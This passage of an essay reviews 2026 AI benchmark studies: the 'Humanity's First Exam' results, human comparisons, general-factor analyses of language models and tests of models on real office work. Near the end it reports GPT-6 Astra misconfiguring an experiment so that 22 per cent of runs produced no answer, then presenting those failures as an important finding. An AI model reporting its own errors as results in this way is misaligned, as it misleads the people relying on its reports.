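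Some failures came from refusals rather than a lack of ability. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to answer 1.6 per cent of the time, and its family score would rise from 63.0 to 67.4 per cent if those refusals counted as correct.

Kelly's team had Claude Fable 5.2 classify the wrong answers, and it attributed 73 per cent of them to errors of visual perception, mainly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. A second model chose the same cause in 84 per cent of cases, but people only spot-checked the labels. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort raised its family score from 55 to 98 per cent on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 67 to 70 per cent on vision. This also points to perception, because thinking for longer doesn't help much if the model has misread the picture.

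In 8 per cent of the wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of an altered puzzle or accepted a false premise, the same mistake GPT-3.5 made with the see-through bag. This happened in less than 1 per cent of all attempts, but most of the prompts are not altered puzzles, and the team doesn't give a failure rate for the ones that are.

### How people would do on the same test

All of these figures come from questions that the team selected because models had failed them, so GPT-6.2 Astra's error rate on ordinary easy questions is probably lower than the one in 45 implied by its score of 97.8 per cent. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that 16 of the 18 models came out after they had finished collecting questions, so they didn't select the questions because those particular models had failed them.

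People were right 90.8 per cent of the time on the final 136 seeds. Twelve of the 18 models did better than that on single attempts, although their scores include the variants. The 90.8 per cent figure also overstates human accuracy, because the team used the same answers to decide which seeds to keep. People were right 80.3 per cent of the time across all 315 seeds.

No person took the 16-attempt test. A person with a 90.8 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt would get four in a row right 68 per cent of the time, and 16 in a row 21 per cent of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the worst of the 18 models, scored 19 per cent.

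Real people would probably do better than 21 per cent, because someone who can solve a question once can usually solve it again, though they might get bored and careless after many questions about coloured letters. The closest evidence is that all four people solved 86 of the 136 seeds, or 63 per cent, but each person tried each seed only once. When Kelly's team looked only at the families built on those 86 seeds, the models were about as inconsistent as before, so their failures aren't confined to questions that some people find tricky. People might also look unreliable if they had to be right 16 times out of 16.

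People and models did differ in which tasks were harder for them. People were least accurate on mathematical and symbolic tasks (76 per cent) and most accurate on vision (84 per cent), while models scored 98 per cent on mathematical and symbolic tasks and 83 per cent on vision. Across 19 categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. With so few categories, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.25 to −0.85.

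Part of this correlation may come from how the team chose the questions. Current models are so good at arithmetic and logic that a writer has to set a long, fiddly question to make them fail, and people without a calculator will get it wrong too. With pictures, a writer can make a model fail on something that people see at a glance. The filter would then make people look weak where models are strong. The human and model figures also come from different sets of questions, since the models' scores cover only the 136 final seeds.

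### Mistakes that people make too

When a model gets a question right and then fails after a trivial change, critics often conclude that it was matching patterns rather than reasoning. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) tested whether people also fail after such changes. They wrote 433 short problems about someone called Ali, each with a blank and two possible answers. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader chooses whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The problems fall into 11 categories, such as changes of state, changes of position and compass directions. In half of the formats the reader fills in the outcome, and in the other half the cause.

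The researchers compared 142 people with 46 language models. People got 71 per cent right, where guessing would give 50. Their accuracy also changed with details that shouldn't matter. For example, a painting that is north of Ali is still north of Ali after Ali turns around. People got such questions right 58 per cent of the time for nearby things like paintings and 64 per cent of the time for distant ones like Chicago.

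The largest difference came from changing a drink to a food. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79 per cent of people said the coffee would get colder, but fewer than 1 per cent said the same of stew.

Gemma 4 12B, a small model from Google, struggled with the same kinds of problem as people. Its results correlated with people's at 0.89 across the combinations of category and format. This is the most favourable figure available, because the researchers chose the model that matched people best, and averaging over a category removes much of the noise. The correlation was 0.40 on a set of problems that differed only in details, such as coffee instead of stew.

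The human errors were not just lapses of attention. A second group saw some of the problems twice, and their accuracy on the two occasions correlated at 0.60. People often repeated a mistake and wrote a justification for it.

Some of these "mistakes" are arguably sensible. Most readers of a story that mentions stew and then a stove expect the two to be connected, so someone who answers "warmer" may be assuming that Ali is about to heat dinner. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) supports this reading. It re-examines a claim that language models understand simple statements less well than people, and argues that the original researchers overestimated people and underestimated the models. Both people and the weaker models had particular trouble with questions that invite a reasonable inference beyond the literal words. Palta and colleagues found a similar problem in Social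 IQa.

Studdiford and Lupyan also studied the models' attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. While a model processed "The painting is North of Ali", they replaced one head's output with its output for "The mountain is North of Ali" or "The painting is South of Ali". They classed a head as content-sensitive if the replacement affected the answer more when the object changed, and as abstraction-sensitive if it did so when the direction changed. The models had both kinds. Switching off the content-sensitive heads quickly made a model's answers less like people's, while switching off the abstraction-sensitive heads had less effect than switching off heads at random.

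The researchers conclude that everyday reasoning relies heavily on pattern matching in people as well as in models. The experiment is convincing about the models, but the evidence about people is indirect because researchers can't switch off parts of a person's brain. People's accuracy varies so much with the content of a problem that one would expect the attention heads that respond to content to resemble them, whatever mechanism people use.

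The strongest models in the study were less like people because they avoided many of the human errors. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.2 scored 87. This helps explain how the correlation could be positive here and negative in *Humanity's First Exam*. Gemma 4 12B was reading short stories that mislead both people and small models, whereas most of the First Exam's errors came from much stronger models misreading pictures. Even in the First Exam, people sometimes made a mistake usually associated with chatbots. When one question asked about an event that had never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty.

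## From a test score to a claim about general intelligence

Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Other models have proved major theorems. Yet Fable 5.2 would be expected to fail at least once in 16 attempts on about a quarter of the question families in *Humanity's First Exam*, with tasks like counting objects or following an arrow.

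People use results like these to argue both for and against a system's general intelligence, but both arguments rest on assumptions that hold much better for children than for machines. Some say that a system that fails such easy questions can't be generally intelligent, which treats childlike common sense as necessary for general intelligence. Others say that a system that passes must be generally intelligent, which treats that common sense as sufficient.

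### "It fails, so it isn't"

Mueller and Minsky ended their paper by doubting that anyone could call AI systems intelligent while children's questions were beyond them. This argument assumes that a generally intelligent system must be able to do what the questions require, and that a wrong answer shows a system can't do it. For Mueller and Minsky, the questions require combining existing knowledge to answer something one has never been asked before, which they call a hallmark of human-level intelligence.

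Treating a wrong answer as proof of inability was more reasonable in 2015, when researchers expected systems to fail nearly all such questions. Now that failures are rare, other explanations matter more, such as the model misreading a picture, refusing to answer, or giving a sensible answer that isn't in the answer key.

Whether the ability is necessary for general intelligence depends on how many wrong answers are allowed. If one wrong answer ruled out general intelligence, people would fail too. People got some of the seed questions in *Humanity's First Exam* wrong, and nearly everyone in Studdiford and Lupyan's study missed the question about the stew.

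A more reasonable version of the argument relies only on lasting failure at a whole kind of task. Mental rotation is a good candidate, since all 22 models in LEVANTE-bench scored roughly at chance on it. Failing these picture questions doesn't by itself show a lack of general intelligence, since a person blind from birth can't answer them either. But a blind person can compare two objects by touch, so their difficulty is with the pictures rather than rotation. Some models still struggle when a rotation problem is written out in words, which makes their failure more serious, because difficulty with pictures can't fully explain it.

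How serious this weakness is depends on what one means by general intelligence. Brooks's list includes the object recognition of a two-year-old, so a model that often miscounts the objects in a picture might not qualify. Someone who mainly cares about solving hard problems in many academic subjects would hardly mind. A system that can prove the theorems clearly has a great deal of intelligence, even if it loses track of tangled lines, so the strict version of the argument is hard to believe. But proving them doesn't show that this intelligence is general.

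### "It passes, so it is"

This argument assumes that the system reached its answers by the reasoning the questions are meant to require, and not from memory or clues in the wording. Mueller and Minsky thought readers were unlikely to have heard their questions before, but we can't assume the same of a language model, because its training data may include the magazine that published them. The argument also assumes that a system that can reason in this way can do most of the other things that general intelligence involves.

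Few people would say that passing a children's test is enough to show general intelligence, and Mueller and Minsky didn't. People usually base that claim on harder tests. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said it was not unreasonable to believe that the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had begun. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) points out that this is different from saying that Astra had passed a test that measures AGI.

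Marcus (2026) replied on launch day in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He found the model impressive, but wrote that its success on a well-known reasoning test was not proof of AGI, and he expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. Ethan Mollick, who writes about the practical use of AI, took a middle position two months later, calling Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", according to Mowshowitz.

Harder tests are better evidence than children's questions, but somebody still has to show that a system that does well on the test will do well on tasks outside it.

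### Why a short test tells so much about a child

Psychologists can assume that a child's score on one test reflects a more general ability because they have checked that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The correlation between two different tests averages about 0.45 to 0.50, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023). A child who scores one standard deviation above average on vocabulary is therefore expected to score nearly half a standard deviation above average on picture puzzles.

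When all the correlations are positive, a statistician can summarise much of the variation with one number per person, called the general factor. This is Spearman's *g*. Suppose there are K tests and every pair has the same correlation r. The share of the variance that this one number captures is then

share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

With 12 tests and a correlation of 0.45, the share is 5.95 / 12, or about 50 per cent. Ilić and Gignac say the usual range for people is 40 to 50 per cent.

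A psychologist can estimate a child's position on this factor from a few short tests, even though the tests have little to do with most of what a child does. If the general factor is all that the tests have in common, a single test correlates with it at √0.45, or 0.67. The total of five tests correlates with it at 0.90, because each test's peculiarities partly cancel out.

Psychologists don't agree on why the general factor exists. Spearman thought there was one underlying capacity. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same pattern of correlations would appear if each test drew on many small, separate abilities and the tests shared some of them. It makes little difference who was right when predicting a child's other scores, but it matters more for an AI system, because a pattern seen in people, whose cause is unknown, may not carry over to a new kind of system.

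### General factors among models

Researchers have looked for the same pattern in language models by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, slightly higher than in people. But three factors described the results better than one, and together they explained 82 per cent of the variance. The researchers interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word). The three factors were moderately correlated, so a general factor could still lie behind them. The fit was poor because there were so few models, although a second method gave similar factors.

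Ilić and Gignac used far more models. They started with 3,862 from a public repository and removed near-copies until 591 were left. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the average correlation between the 12 tests was 0.73 and that a general factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance. A smaller factor combined specialist knowledge with reading and writing.

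Two newer studies found even stronger general factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75 per cent of the variance. The researchers took this as a sign that many benchmarks measure much the same thing. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that one factor explained 90 per cent of the variance among 19 models with scores on all five of his chosen benchmarks.

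| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% by three factors together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% by one factor |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% by one factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% by one factor |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the studies used different methods and a small set of tests inflates the share. With only five tests, even the human correlation of 0.45 would give 56 per cent. Still, the general factor seems to be at least as strong among models as among people.

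A general factor shows that the same models tend to score higher than others across different tests, but it doesn't show how capable those models are. If three models scored 10, 20 and 30 per cent on every test, one factor would explain all of the variance, even though none of them did well on any test.

Factor analysis also can't reveal a weakness that all models share. If every model performs at chance on mental rotation, the scores hardly vary, so they can't correlate with scores on other tests. The model with the best mathematics score would then be no better at rotation than the model with the worst.

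The factor is also less useful for comparing the best models with each other. Correlations shrink when models are close in ability, much as height predicts success at basketball better in a school than in a professional league. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that combines more than 50 benchmarks into one index, put GPT-6 Astra clearly ahead of every other model. But the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 61 points, the same as OpenAI's previous model and five fewer than Claude Fable 5.1 (Pixel Magazine, *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI*, 2026). Rankings also depend on the subject tested. Epoch gave Astra a record 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

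Krakauer thinks the general factor may already be weakening. On four benchmarks, it explained 92 per cent of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64 per cent among those released from September 2024 on, when companies began to train models specifically to reason at length. The later group has only four models, so the evidence for a decline is tentative.

His other evidence of specialisation, that most correlations between the five benchmarks were negative after he removed the general factor, is weaker than it looks. When five tests contribute about equally to a factor, the scores left after removing it must add up to roughly zero for each model, so the average correlation will be close to −1/4 whatever the tests measure. His average was −0.24. The pairs that stayed positively correlated are more informative. These were competition mathematics with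 advanced science questions, and school arithmetic with programming.

### Why a general factor might not mean general ability

A general factor could appear among models even if nothing a model learned in one subject helped it in another. Suppose one model is trained on a tenth of the web and another on all of it. The second is trained on more recipes, proofs and programs, so it does better on questions about all three. Across many models trained on different amounts of the web, scores in cooking, mathematics and programming would therefore be strongly correlated. Thomson explained the general factor in people in a similar way.

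Size would have a similar effect, since bigger models can store more of what they read. If two abilities are related only because both increase with size, the correlation between them should equal the product of their correlations with size. In the study by Burnell and colleagues, size correlated with comprehension at 0.70 and with reasoning at 0.51, which gives a product of 0.36. The actual correlation between comprehension and reasoning was 0.51, so size could account for about 70 per cent of it. For the other two pairs of factors, size could account for about 80 per cent of one correlation and all of the other. These figures are rough because the study included only 29 models.

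Progress over time also strengthens the correlations between test scores. Early models do badly on all the tests and recent ones do well on most, so putting them together is like testing children aged five to twelve as one group, where shoe size would predict reading ability because both increase with age. Psychologists avoid this by comparing children of the same age. Krakauer did something similar by measuring how far each model was above or below the trend for its release date. This reduced the share of variation explained by the general factor from 90 to 77 per cent, so release date accounted for only a small part of the high figure. The adjustment doesn't remove differences in size and training data, which can be large even among models released in the same month.

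Many of the 591 models in Ilić and Gignac's sample are also related to each other, because developers often take a public model and train it a little further. Ilić and Gignac removed near-copies, partly by comparing names, but families of similar models may remain, which would make the sample less varied than its size suggests. The results barely changed in larger samples with more near-copies, but that doesn't show whether they would hold for independent models.

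A better test would be an experiment: train a model on one skill and check whether its scores rise on unrelated ones. A rise would be evidence of something general inside the model, which correlations between finished models can't show. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or achievement, by which they mean expertise gained from training.

They also make the question easier by adopting Gignac and Szodorai's earlier proposal to define artificial general intelligence as this pattern of positive correlations, at whatever level of ability. Even weak models could have it by that definition. Most people who argue about AGI have a level in mind, usually a human one, so a strong correlation wouldn't settle their argument.

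### Learning quickly or knowing a lot

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet objected to treating benchmark scores as measures of intelligence, which he defined as efficiency in acquiring new skills. A score measures skill, and a developer can produce as much skill as needed by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data. Two systems with the same score may therefore differ greatly in intelligence. The more intelligent one reached that score with less prior knowledge and less practice, on tasks less like those it had seen before.

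Passing a set of children's questions is therefore weak evidence of general intelligence. A model that has read a thousand explanations of locks might answer a question about locks better than a child who has never thought about them, and still show less intelligence in Chollet's sense.

Chollet also wrote the first set of ARC puzzles, which use coloured grids, to test learning with as little help from prior knowledge as possible. In the third version, ARC-AGI-3, the system plays unfamiliar games with no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all the games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It uses the tests to measure the remaining gap. Like Mueller and Minsky, it reasons that machines lack something as long as they can't do things people find easy.

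The gap closed quickly on this version. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent when it could carry only its own notes from one step to the next, and 99.9 per cent with software that also preserved its earlier reasoning. On 96 per cent of the levels, it needed fewer actions than the median person. In December, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100 per cent with the same kind of software, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

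So a model does learn efficiently in these games if we count only its actions within the game. Chollet's definition also counts what a system has learned beforehand, and by that measure models do much worse. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens in 2020. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need more than sixty 80-year lifetimes to read that much. Chollet apparently doesn't think AGI has arrived, but Pixel Magazine reports that he found progress twice as fast as he had expected and moved his forecast earlier.

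A critic could reply that efficiency is the wrong thing to measure. A hospital that wants a diagnosis doesn't care how many cases the doctor had to study. If a system can already do nearly everything people can, it seems odd to deny that it is generally intelligent just because it needed a lot of training. Chollet's best answer is that nobody can train a system in advance for every situation, so it will eventually have to learn something new. This answer predicts that highly trained models will fail in situations their training didn't cover, and it gets weaker each time a model copes with one.

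Efficiency is also hard to measure. Nobody knows how to put a child's years of seeing and touching things on the same scale as the text a model is trained on, or how much to subtract for abilities that come from evolution. The same model's score can also vary widely with the software around it, as the gap between 62.7 and 99.9 per cent shows.

### Whether any list of tasks is long enough

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) that no benchmark can measure general ability. Their title comes from a *Sesame Street* picture book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. He walks through rooms with odd categories, then reaches a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

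Raji and colleagues object to researchers treating benchmarks as measures of general ability. Particular people choose the items, at a particular time and for their own reasons. BrainPlay, for example, has questions about spiders, swim coaches and friendship because editors thought children would enjoy them. A finite set of items can't contain every task, and there is no complete list of tasks from which to draw a fair sample. Raji and colleagues would prefer benchmarks that claim less, and tests made for specific uses.

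Every test is finite, but people still learn from tests. A pollster can estimate the views of millions from a thousand voters, and nobody tests a doctor on every disease. Polling is an imperfect comparison, because a pollster can sample at random from a known set of voters, whereas nobody can sample at random from all possible tasks. But if scores on old benchmarks regularly predict scores on new ones that other people wrote later, they contain information about tasks outside the old benchmarks. Studies of general factors suggest that such predictions often hold, as long as the new task is also a benchmark.

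*A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as an AI system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of an educated adult. The paper bases its list of abilities on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which summarises about a century of research on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. The list has ten broad abilities, including general knowledge, reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each weighted at 10 per cent. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent in total and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent.

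This answers part of Raji's complaint, because the categories come from research on people rather than from whatever data was available. It also gives researchers something definite to disagree about. For example, GPT-5 scored zero on storing new long-term memories. A collection of children's questions would never reveal this large gap, because each question takes a few seconds and doesn't test whether a system remembers next week what it learned today.

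The theory's main weakness is that it describes people. Psychologists separate reading and writing from specialist knowledge because some people are good at one and not the other. Ilić and Gignac found that the two merged into one factor among models, and Burnell and colleagues found only three factors in total. A list of abilities based on models might have different headings and include things that no psychologist thought to test because everybody can do them. An average can also hide gaps, as ConceptNet's verbal IQ showed. A system could score 90 per cent overall with no long-term memory, and few employers would regard it as the equal of an educated adult.

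### Predicting the next answer

Zhou and colleagues avoid having to define it by using their 18 demand scales to predict whether a particular model will answer a question correctly. For each model and scale, they plot how often the model succeeds at each level of demand. They take the model's ability on that scale to be the level at which its success rate falls to half. A program trained on these results then estimates the model's chance of success on a new question from that question's ratings alone.

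These predictions were better than those of two alternatives that used the question's text directly, especially on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks. Prediction is a useful standard for any claim about general ability. For example, someone who says a model is good at spatial reasoning should be able to predict which spatial questions it will get right.

The method works only if the scales include whatever makes a question hard for the model. Following a line through a tangle would get low ratings on most scales, since it needs no knowledge and hardly any reasoning, but Gemini 3 Pro Preview got most such questions wrong. Zhou and colleagues used text questions, where this problem is less common. With pictures, someone would have to find out what models have trouble with and add scales for it, and those scales might not correspond to anything people find difficult.

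Most benchmark builders don't check their predictions. *Measuring what Matters*, a 2025 review by Andrew Bean and colleagues with 29 expert reviewers, examined 445 language-model benchmarks for evidence of construct validity. Around half were meant to measure something with no clear or agreed definition, such as reasoning. Only 16 per cent used statistical tests when comparing models, so many reported differences could be due to chance.

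HellaSwag scores are hard to interpret because nobody has established what the test measures. Ilić and Gignac used it as a test of fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Burnell and colleagues labelled it domain knowledge, then found that its scores were related to performance on summarising news articles and almost unrelated to the reasoning factor. Earlier researchers had also shown that models can choose the right answer to most items without seeing the question. A high score might therefore be evidence of fluid reasoning, domain knowledge, the ability involved in summarising, or just the ability to spot clumsy sentences.

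### Elementary questions and real work

A score on elementary questions would be more useful if it predicted something people care about, but there is little evidence that it does. In Krakauer's data, Winogrande, a large set of questions like the one about the trophy and the suitcase, had a correlation of only 0.42 with a set of competition mathematics problems. This was the lowest figure among eight benchmarks, whose correlations averaged 0.82. A correlation of 0.42 means that Winogrande scores account for about 18% of the variance in mathematics scores. Few models had both scores, so the correlation could change with more data.

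Mathematics problems are still test questions, and many people want to know whether a model can do a job. Epoch AI has tried to find out by giving models tasks its own staff do, such as designing a graphic, planning a research project or drafting a short article, and marking the results by the standards it applies to employees. The first large round, in October 2026, included six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

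GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, with an average of 65 per cent of the points. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is a failing score, because Epoch would reject or send back every piece of that work if a person had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on those that required judgement. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch dropped that task from the test as too easy and now partly automates it.

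Astra made one of its mistakes while running a trial experiment on other models. It set the limit on their output too low, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer, and it then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. BrainPlay has a type of question about finding the cause of a failure, which Mueller and Minsky called debugging. In one, a family is watching television when the reception fails, and the child has to say what might have caused it. Astra could almost certainly suggest several causes if asked, but nobody asked it to explain the missing answers in its own experiment, and it didn't look for a cause unprompted.

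Epoch repeated the exercise with six newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard for an employee on any task, including the two at the top of Epoch's benchmark index. Those two were roughly level on the index, which combines dozens of benchmarks, but Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra on the work tasks.

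GPT-6.2 Astra was much more consistent than Fable 5.2 on the elementary questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, so anyone who used that test to choose an assistant for Epoch would have picked the worse one. Two models are too few to show that scores on the exam and on office tasks are unrelated, and over half of the exam's questions involve pictures, which many office tasks don't. There doesn't seem to be a study that compares the two kinds of score across many models.

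Hong, Burnham and Bye give several reasons why a model's benchmark scores might not match its performance at work. Benchmark builders choose tasks that are easy to mark, they often measure progress against older models rather than people, and companies sometimes train models for the test. Partly correct results also count for less at work, where somebody has to find and fix each mistake.

The figures for paid work are low but rising. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent can complete a real freelance project, such as an architecture or animation job, at least as well as the professional who was paid for it. When the index came out, the best agent managed this on 2.5 per cent of the projects. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. By then, models could already answer most children's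 questions in text, so those questions could no longer have revealed this improvement.
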